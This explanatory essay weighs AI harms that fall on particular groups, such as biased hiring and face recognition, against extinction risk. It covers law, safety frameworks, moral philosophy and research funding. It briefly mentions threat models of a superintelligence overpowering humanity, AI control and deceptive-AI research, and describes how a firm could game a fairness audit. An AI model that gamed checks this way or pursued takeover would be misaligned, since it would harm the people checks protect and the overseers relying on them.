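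Shared risk therefore deters a selfish developer only if it believes in the danger, has a fairly modest gain at stake and doesn't expect a rival to take its place. Risk concentrated on other people hardly deters it at all, because a developer that bears almost none of the harm goes ahead even if it has no rivals and knows exactly how much harm it will do. A partial catastrophe can deter it nearly as little. If good doctors or a remote house cut the developer's own chance of dying in the disaster to one in ten, its expected loss would fall from 15 to 1.5.

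### Making the developer pay

A law can add to a developer's loss by fining it or making it compensate victims. Both the amount and the chance of having to pay matter. Suppose a system earns its developer 10 and does 100 in harm, and the developer's share of the harm is 0.02, so it loses 2. If victims win full compensation for one-twentieth of the harm, the developer pays another 5. It still makes a profit of 3, even though the system does ten times as much harm as good. To deter the developer, courts would have to award compensation in more cases or award more than the victims lost.

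A company also can't pay more than it owns. A 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, but a company worth $500 million would expect to pay at most $5 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Lawsuits are therefore better at discouraging frequent, moderate harms, such as unfair hiring, than catastrophes.

### Testing each group before release

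Testing a system on each group doesn't cost the developer much, but the results can show customers, journalists and courts who is likely to be harmed. Publishing the results seems to help. Microsoft rebalanced its training photographs after an outside audit exposed its system's errors, and several face recognition companies have narrowed the gaps between groups that the US government measures and publishes.

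New York City has required such tests for certain hiring software since July 2023. Employers that use the software need a yearly independent audit and must publish how often it selects people of each sex and race. When researchers from Cornell University and other institutions checked 391 employers a few months after the requirement took effect, they found published audits from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their software is covered. That discretion makes the law very hard to enforce.

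In Europe, privacy law can hinder testing AI for bias. A developer can't find out whether its software fails Roma applicants without knowing which applicants are Roma, and European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and religion. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, relaxes this restriction. Developers and users of AI may now process such data to find and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. They can't pass the data on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

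The amendment states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the Act's "high-risk" category. The duty for developers of high-risk systems has not yet taken effect.

### Impact assessments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk according to its use. The list in the European Commission's *AI Act* includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The July amendment postponed the rules for these systems and added a ban, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) and an independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, set out:

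| Rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. By October 2026 they had published one of those standards.

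Impact assessments are in the first row, so they now start in December 2027. Before using a high-risk system, an organisation will have to write down how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what could harm them, who will supervise it, and how people can complain. It must then send the results to a regulator. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI doesn't have to do an assessment.

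*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, criticises the limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards of the article's fundamental rights impact assessments. Fry (2025) argues more broadly, in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, that regulators who sort technologies by risk have to decide whose risk counts, and that they tend to reproduce existing views about whose interests matter most. The assessments partly address this by requiring organisations to name the groups they might harm.

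Nobody has yet had to complete an Article 27 assessment, so we don't know how well they will work. The Dutch tax authority would have needed one for its childcare benefit model. It would have had to describe the risk to migrant families and how they could complain, which might have alerted a regulator years earlier. But the same officials who searched for fraud by nationality would have written the assessment, and Article 27 itself doesn't stop an organisation from going ahead after it finds a serious risk.

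The ban on sexual images gives companies a much stronger incentive. It covers tools built to make such images, as well as general tools that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and a fine that grows with sales is harder to treat as an ordinary business expense. However, the ban is only days old, and it is unknown whether any regulator will impose such a fine.

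### Discrimination law in the United States

Under the American employment law doctrine of "disparate impact", an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that shuts out one group far more than others, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. The doctrine is well suited to biased software, which usually picks up its bias from data without anyone intending it.

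The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the government legal advice, concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

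The Justice Department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because an employer afraid of unequal results might hire by race to avoid them. This worry has some basis, since several language models in the hiring audit favoured Black-sounding names, possibly because developers had overcorrected. But employers can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for example by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job.

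The opinion doesn't repeal anything, and workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves under federal or state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The EEOC would not have sued over most biased software anyway. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 substantive EEOC lawsuits in the year to September 2026, across all kinds of discrimination and a workforce of more than 150 million.

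In 2022 the EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 in 2023, roughly $1,800 for each of some 200 applicants. Somebody had deliberately programmed those age limits, so the case didn't depend on disparate impact. If the software had learned the same preference from past hiring decisions, the applicants would probably have needed that doctrine to win, and the EEOC may now leave such cases alone.

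### Colorado's two laws

States can also give developers more reason to prevent uneven harm. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against "algorithmic discrimination" that would have put duties on developers, but it never took effect. xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

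Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as new California rules on automated decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower than the old law but still significant. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its results. That change is sensible if the state enforces the law.

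Colorado may not enforce its AI rules for a while. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the xAI lawsuit had suspended enforcement. The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. That would spare most biased software, since the bias is rarely intentional.

The federal government is opposing state AI laws. In July 2026 it published a proposal against them, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The next month it backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on nudify tools (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

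Connecticut has tried a more modest measure, requiring employers since October 2026 to say whether AI was involved when they give official notice of layoffs. This costs employers almost nothing, and over time it could help researchers work out how many jobs AI has eliminated, though employers may not always know or admit its role.

### Suing the company that makes the software

In 2023, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He alleges that Workday's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026). He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

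Mobley v. Workday could change who pays for biased hiring software. If only employers were liable, Mobley would have to sue each one over a single rejection, and no employer could fix the software for the others. Workday could fix it for all of them, but would bear almost none of the harm if it weren't liable. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she let other applicants over 40 join the case.

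In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the latest claims (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights law didn't apply. Lin called this position "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

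Workday denies discriminating, and after more than three years of litigation, no court has decided whether its software did. The case has given software makers a reason to worry, but the prospect of paying years later, if at all, is a weak deterrent.

A settlement in Detroit is better evidence that lawsuits can change behaviour. Police there arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after a false face recognition match. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a photo lineup that followed directly from one. Only the city, whose police had misused the software, had to pay, so the software's makers got no new reason to reduce false matches.

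### What frontier safety frameworks cover

The largest AI developers also make rules for themselves. In their frontier safety frameworks, they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describe what they will do if a model reaches one. They might add safeguards or delay the release.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) finds that these frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could treat Black users much worse in decisions about housing or jobs without triggering any of the promised steps.

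Silva names two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, lists discriminatory outcomes among the harms that ordinary use can cause.

Developers often publish the results of bias tests when they release a model, but most frameworks set no threshold at which bad results would commit them to holding the model back.

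There is a reasonable case for leaving discrimination out, because ordinary law already covers it and a company can correct a biased model after release, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus. The legal argument is weaker now that the federal government has retreated from enforcing that law, and correcting a model doesn't give people back the months they spent in jail because of it.

California's 2025 act on frontier AI has a similar scope. It requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that wrongly denied loans to 10,000 people, one at a time, would not meet that definition.

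Silva argues that the frameworks also influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funding. An analysis of 69,290 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 found 2,182 on AI safety, of which eight mentioned race and none focused on it. Part of this gap comes from the method. A language model put each paper in a single category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a safety researcher's paper on racial bias would probably count as ethics. The analysis shows that the two fields divide the work, but not that the frameworks caused the division.

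### Costs, gamed tests and missing tools

Businesses object most often to the cost of complying. The European Commission has estimated this cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Spread over 100,000 job applicants, that is 24 to 40 cents each, but for a start-up with ten small customers it is at least €2,385 per customer. A fixed cost like this favours large companies and could strengthen the few firms that already dominate AI.

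*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postponed the problem. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost. The complaint is fair, but a proper estimate would also have to count the harm the rules prevent, and businesses have less reason to ask for that.

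Companies can also pass a test without treating anyone better. Suppose an employer interviews 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 100 of 1,000 female ones, so women are selected half as often. It could raise that ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, the traditional American warning line, by interviewing another 60 women chosen at random and rejecting them all. Checking who is hired would expose this trick, but a company that knows the test in advance can look for another way to pass. Common measures of fairness also conflict, so a company may be able to choose one on which it does well.

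The hardest objection is that rules can take useful tools away from the people they are meant to protect. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Those risks were real, but some lonely students say the app kept them from suicide, and the order would also have cut off Italians in their position.

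A rule that demanded equal accuracy could have the same effect. For example, an app might spot 90 percent of skin cancers on light skin and 75 percent on dark skin, while a family doctor spots 60 percent on both. Banning the app until it was equally accurate would leave 15 more cancers undetected in every 100 dark-skinned patients who had the disease. The developer could also comply by making the app worse for light-skinned patients, which would help nobody. It would be better to compare the app with the doctor and publish its accuracy for each group, so that dark-skinned patients would know that an all-clear is less reliable for them.

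## Whether extinction deserves priority over harm to some

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

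Parfit was counting the future that extinction would prevent as well as the deaths. By deaths alone, his ranking would be reversed. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the 99 percent war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone else would add 82 million. But the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. Survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild and have that future.

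He thought utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, should agree with him because extinction would prevent all the happy lives still to come. He thought people who care more about science, art or justice should agree too, because humanity had barely started on them.

The argument depends on whether the survivors would recover. Call the value of humanity's future *F*, measured in lives, and the chance that survivors of the 99 percent war eventually rebuild *r*. If peace would secure that future for certain, the losses are:

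*from peace to the 99 percent war: 8.1 billion + (1 − r) × F*

*from the 99 percent war to extinction: 82 million + r × F*

At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another million years would bring 130 trillion people, so *F* is much larger than the number of people now alive. Extinction therefore adds more to the loss than the 99 percent war does only if *r* is above about one-half. It adds nine times as much if *r* is 0.9, but if *r* is 0.3, the war that leaves 82 million survivors already causes most of the loss. Someone who shares Parfit's values but doubts that survivors would recover should therefore fear a large partial catastrophe almost as much as extinction.

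Recovery seems fairly likely after an ordinary disaster, since 82 million survivors would be roughly as many people as were alive 3,000 years ago, and they would have books and tools. The chance of recovery is harder to judge after a populectomy, because the killers would control what happened next.

### Counting only people who exist

Many people would leave *F* out of the calculation. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist don't count as somebody. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) that people who never exist because AI has eliminated humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". On this view, going from the 99 percent war to extinction adds 82 million deaths, about a hundredth of the loss from the war itself.

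Jecker and colleagues quote two philosophers who argue for protecting humanity's future. Toby Ord calls it "profoundly parochial" to risk that future for an advantage limited to the present. William MacAskill asks us to imagine living every human life in turn, including future ones. Someone who expected to live all those lives would presumably want the people of this century to be careful.

Jecker and colleagues answer that the people making these arguments are mostly white, male, Western and highly educated, so they shouldn't presume to speak for all humanity. That is a good reason to look for blind spots in the arguments, but it doesn't refute them. A more direct weakness of MacAskill's thought experiment is that it treats future people as if they were already waiting for their turn to live, which people with a person-affecting view deny.

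Person-affecting views have a serious problem too, which Parfit also described. Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will leak in 300 years. Its decision also slightly changes who meets whom and when they have children, so by the time the waste leaks, the people it poisons would never have existed if the government had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, the decision was worse for none of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to object. Most people find that hard to accept. Philosophers have proposed looser versions that avoid the problem, but none has won general agreement.

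Extinction is still a serious concern for those who reject Parfit's conclusion. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. But rejecting his conclusion changes how extinction compares with disasters that leave survivors. For someone who counts only existing people, an engineered disease that killed half of humanity would be half as bad as extinction, whereas for Parfit it would be a tiny fraction as bad, provided that the survivors recovered.

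### Extra weight for the worst off

Some philosophers, called prioritarians, think a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. One simple way to express this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare instead of welfare itself. Raising a poor person's welfare from 1 to 4 then adds 1 to the total, while raising a rich person's from 81 to 84 adds only 0.17, about a sixth as much.

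Prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to the interests of the worse off, have an additional reason to care about differential harm when it falls on people who are already badly off, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. But extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, so the extra weight doesn't by itself favour working on present harms. Unless it is extreme, it also can't outweigh trillions of future lives. It could change priorities for someone who counts only existing people and thinks extinction is unlikely.

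### Three lotteries with the same expected deaths

Even with the number of deaths fixed, it can matter who faces the risk and whether people die together. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, are in danger and a policymaker can choose between three lotteries:

| | Heads | Tails | Ana's risk | Ben's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | Ana dies | Ana dies | 100% | 0% | 1 |
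| One at random | Ana dies | Ben dies | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Shared fate | Both die | Both live | 50% | 50% | 1 |

A policymaker who looks only at expected deaths would be indifferent among the three patterns. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, analyses the same patterns for three people and finds four separate concerns that could justify preferring one pattern over another.

He gives life a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and uses an average that penalises inequality. It takes the square root of each number, averages the roots and squares the result. For one 0 and one 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but this one is only 0.25. The penalty can apply to differences between people's chances, between their outcomes, between the possible numbers of survivors, or between the possible fates of one person. Applied to Ana and Ben, the method gives these scores, where higher is better:

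| Concern | Named victim | One at random | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for Ana and Ben | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal outcomes for Ana and Ben | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Avoiding a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Less uncertainty for each person | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row favours the named victim because Ana and Ben both know their fate, though knowing does little to help Ana. Bovens grants that this ranking can seem inhumane when the danger is contaminated food, but he finds it reasonable in other cases. For example, if base-jumping and urban cycling kill the same number of people, a city might sensibly spend its safety budget on the cyclists, because the jumpers chose a much greater danger.

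Extinction resembles the shared fate. Everyone has the same chance of dying and the same outcome, so it is perfectly fair. It is also as catastrophic as possible, so aversion to catastrophe is a reason to worry about it that doesn't apply to most differential harm. Harm that reliably falls on one group, such as false matches in a face recognition system, is closer to the named victim. It is unfair in a way that extinction is not, which is a separate reason to worry about it.

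*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes fairness in the process that exposes people to risk from fairness in who dies. For example, choosing one victim by coin toss is fair only in the first sense.

The conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe goes back to Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose again that Ana is certain to die and Ben is safe. The policymaker could make this fairer by giving each an independent 50 percent risk of death. The expected number of deaths would still be one, but there would now be a 25 percent chance that both die. Spreading independent risks more evenly always makes the number of deaths less predictable, so a policymaker can't have both equal risks and the smallest chance of a disaster.

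*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) points out that this result requires people's risks to be independent. If a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben dies, their risks are equal, but they cannot both die. AI risks are often far from independent, since one flaw in a popular model can hurt all its users at once.

### When dying together is better or worse

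It isn't obvious that catastrophes deserve extra weight. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) cites an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has the same chance of dying however they divide themselves up, but if they all fly together, none of them would be left to grieve. But the American president and vice-president avoid travelling together because the country needs one of them to survive.

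Extinction has features of both cases. It would leave no widows or orphans, but it would also leave nobody to continue human life, which is why Parfit considers it worse than the sum of its deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives another reason, which doesn't depend on future generations. He compares losing 200 lives for certain, a 50 percent chance of losing 400, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected loss is 200 in every case, but Sunstein would deal with the largest disaster first. He thinks that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people, presumably because the country itself might collapse.

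Most people in surveys don't give catastrophes this extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. People tended to accept the risk of a larger disaster in 13 of them and tried to avoid it in three, and the other three were mixed. For example, 67 percent of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20 percent thought the opposite.

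Fairness may explain much of this. In one study, 53 people had to divide a scarce medicine among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10 percent risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. Both plans meant ten expected deaths. All but one participant chose equal doses, even though this made very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely.

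These results suggest that many people would object to differential harm for its own sake. They provide little evidence about views on extinction, because the questions were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Answers also depend heavily on wording. When researchers described a fictional epidemic in terms of lives saved, about 70 percent of participants preferred a certain outcome to a gamble with the same expected deaths. Only about a quarter did when the researchers described the same choice in terms of deaths.

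### Who would gain from taking the risk

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, but some people would lose more years of life than others, and some have more to gain from the technology that might cause it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view for the sake of argument and asks how much risk of extinction existing people should accept in exchange for the medicine that superintelligence could bring. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die while humanity waited. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

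In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, which has probability *x*, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 percent.

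Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should launch at a 97 percent risk, because the simple model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. When he includes that option, the best plan in many cases is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or years before using it fully. He also warns that the models alone don't imply any particular policy.

These limits are averages, and they vary a great deal between people. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, the same calculation would give:

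| | Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| A child | 70 | 22% |
| An average person | 40 | 33% |
| A frail 85-year-old | 5 | 80% |

At a 50 percent risk of extinction, the 85-year-old should want to go ahead and the child should want to stop. Bostrom argues that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also accept more risk, because they have less to lose and may not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. He thinks the poor have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch, so if both count only existing people, a prioritarian could accept more extinction risk than a utilitarian.

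That conclusion depends on which people count as worst off. If 70 years makes a full life and extra years add little, children have the strongest claim, and they would want a later launch. Bostrom rejects that premise because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

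The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only the richest tenth did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the formula would justify any risk below 77 percent. But the other nine-tenths would gain nothing, so no risk would be worth taking for them. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and people might benefit more than others, but leaves the question out of his paper. That question seems central to whether his argument applies, because the people who would decide on a launch are probably among those who would get the medicine.

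Many people also care about more than their own lifespan. A grandmother might refuse a gamble that favours her if it endangers her grandchildren, though Bostrom notes that her grandchildren might accept more risk for her sake. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Where the next dollar goes

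In 2023 an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't mean they matter less now. Wrongful arrests would also cease to matter to someone who died of cancer, but that is no reason to give cancer research all the money spent on courts.

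A donor or government has to compare how much good the next dollar would do for each cause. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's sarcastic question, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" If nets save a life for about $5,000, in line with common estimates, a charity could save about 2,000 people with $10 million. To save as many existing people in expectation, $10 million of safety research would have to lower the probability of extinction by about one in four million. If we also count 130 trillion future people, a reduction of one in 65 billion would be enough.

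No one can measure reductions that small, so the comparison depends on judging whether a particular project helps. A promising project might easily lower the risk by one in four million, but a bad one could raise it, for example by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. Work on present harms often has an advantage because someone can check its results, such as whether a retrained fraud model stops payments to fewer innocent families.

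### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Jecker and colleagues argue that extinction grabs headlines and so diverts attention from present harms. They note that many of the people warning about extinction run AI companies, which have a financial interest in how the public sees the technology. Even if these people have a motive to distract the public, the distraction may not work, and researchers can test whether it does.

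In three online experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others dealt with present harms such as bias and misinformation or with AI's benefits. People who read about existential threats became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms. In all the groups, participants were more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

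This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination. But survey respondents can worry about any number of things at once, while a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Either could cut its work on bias even if everyone involved still cared about it.

In late 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs that concern about extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Several organisations that work on present harms had received major grants that year, and ten foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. Web searches for most of the present harms and the researchers who study them had held steady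 or risen. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Grunewald described each piece of evidence as weak, and disclosed that he worked closer to the people concerned about existential risk than to their critics. Nobody knows how much funding or legislation on present harms there would have been without the extinction warnings. Grants can take many months to arrange, so funders may have decided on some of the 2023 grants before the warnings. The evidence is also three years old, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

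There is still little sign that concern about extinction has caused governments to neglect uneven harm. The American government's retreat from disparate-impact rules is probably the largest recent loss of protection, and the officials responsible said the rules themselves cause discrimination. California's frontier AI act does not cover discrimination, but the state has separate rules on automated decisions.

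### What safety researchers publish

Research conferences offer better data because every accepted paper is public. The November 2026 conference study by Silva and Serena Oduro found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field treats the well-being of wealthy white people as if it were humanity's, and so counts harm to Black people as bias and never as catastrophe.

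Safety research grew extremely quickly over the period:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety's share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled while safety research grew rapidly, and ethics kept a share of between 5 and 7 percent of the total. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research simply drives out ethics research. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025. The overall share might also have risen if safety hadn't attracted so many new researchers, but we can't tell from these counts.

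The lack of safety papers on race partly reflects the study's method, which usually counted work on racial bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and explain that they defined safety narrowly because AI companies use a similar definition to decide which risks require action.

They also checked the words that researchers used, whichever category a paper was in. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety, although some of the others were about safety tools. Several, for example, found that filters against toxic language penalise speakers of African American English, but described this as a problem of ethics or fairness. So the division is real, even if the definition exaggerates it.

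A language model read only titles and abstracts, so the study missed any paper that discussed race only in the body. In the disagreements between models that one of the researchers checked by hand, the first model's only errors about Black communities were failures to notice that a paper named them. So the true number of safety papers that name Black communities may be above zero, though it is probably still very small.

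Safety papers also rarely deal directly with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Much of that work could help prevent extinction, but it could also help with present harms, for example by showing why a model refuses requests in one dialect more often than in another. The count excludes workshops and company reports, where a lot of work on catastrophic risks appears.

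### Could smaller harms add up to an existential one?

If present harms could together cause an existential catastrophe, preventing those harms and preventing extinction would be partly the same task. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to disaster. In the decisive route, a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. In the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

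Her argument draws on the study of complex systems. A disruption, such as a faulty program in a bank, spreads because other institutions depend on that bank, and grows because their reactions make it worse. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly and can't return to its earlier state.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fabricated images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and countries too divided to cooperate go to war.

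Each link is plausible, and the early ones resemble harms that already exist on a smaller scale. It is harder to show that the damage would accumulate, because societies also repair themselves. Suppose, as a rough model, that disruptions destroy 5 percent of a society's original capacity each year, and that people restore a quarter of whatever is missing. The missing share levels off at 20 percent, where repairs equal new damage. If people restore only a tenth each year, the same disruptions push the missing share towards 50 percent. If the point of no return is 40 percent, a society repairing at the faster rate never reaches it, while one repairing at the slower rate does so in the sixteenth year.

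Kasirzadeh's argument therefore needs evidence that AI slows repair as well as causing damage. Distrust could slow repair, since people who believe nothing the government tells them are harder to help in an emergency. But recovery from recent shocks has mostly been fast. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries, and nearly all were working again within about ten days. In April 2025 most of Spain and Portugal lost power, and almost everyone had it back by the next morning. These cases are only mildly reassuring, because neither was an attack, and an attacker could strike again during the repairs.

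She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that they are irreversible. The world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020 and was larger than before the pandemic by the end of 2021.

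Even the collapse in her story would probably leave many survivors, especially in places that depend little on electricity and trade. It would then be a partial and very unequal catastrophe. Whether it was also existential would depend on *r*, the survivors' chance of rebuilding, as Parfit's comparison does. Her story includes no reason why nobody would ever rebuild.

Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need to build models of these processes and check them against history. They could also check whether hospitals, power grids and banks are taking longer to recover from disruptions as they come to rely on AI. Steadily lengthening recovery times would support her view, and stable ones would count against it.

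Her argument also covers only those present harms that could affect whole systems. It is hard to see how a biased hiring tool or a month in jail for the wrong man would help bring down civilisation. Campaigners who defend work on such harms by appealing to existential risk could see the money go to grid security instead, and the harm itself is a better argument for that work.

Kasirzadeh recommends central controls, like those on nuclear weapons, for the risk of sudden takeover by a superintelligence. For accumulating harms, she wants regulators in each sector to track disruptions and share what they find. The second proposal would be worth trying even if she is wrong about collapse, because regulators who measured how long services take to recover could also learn which communities wait longest.
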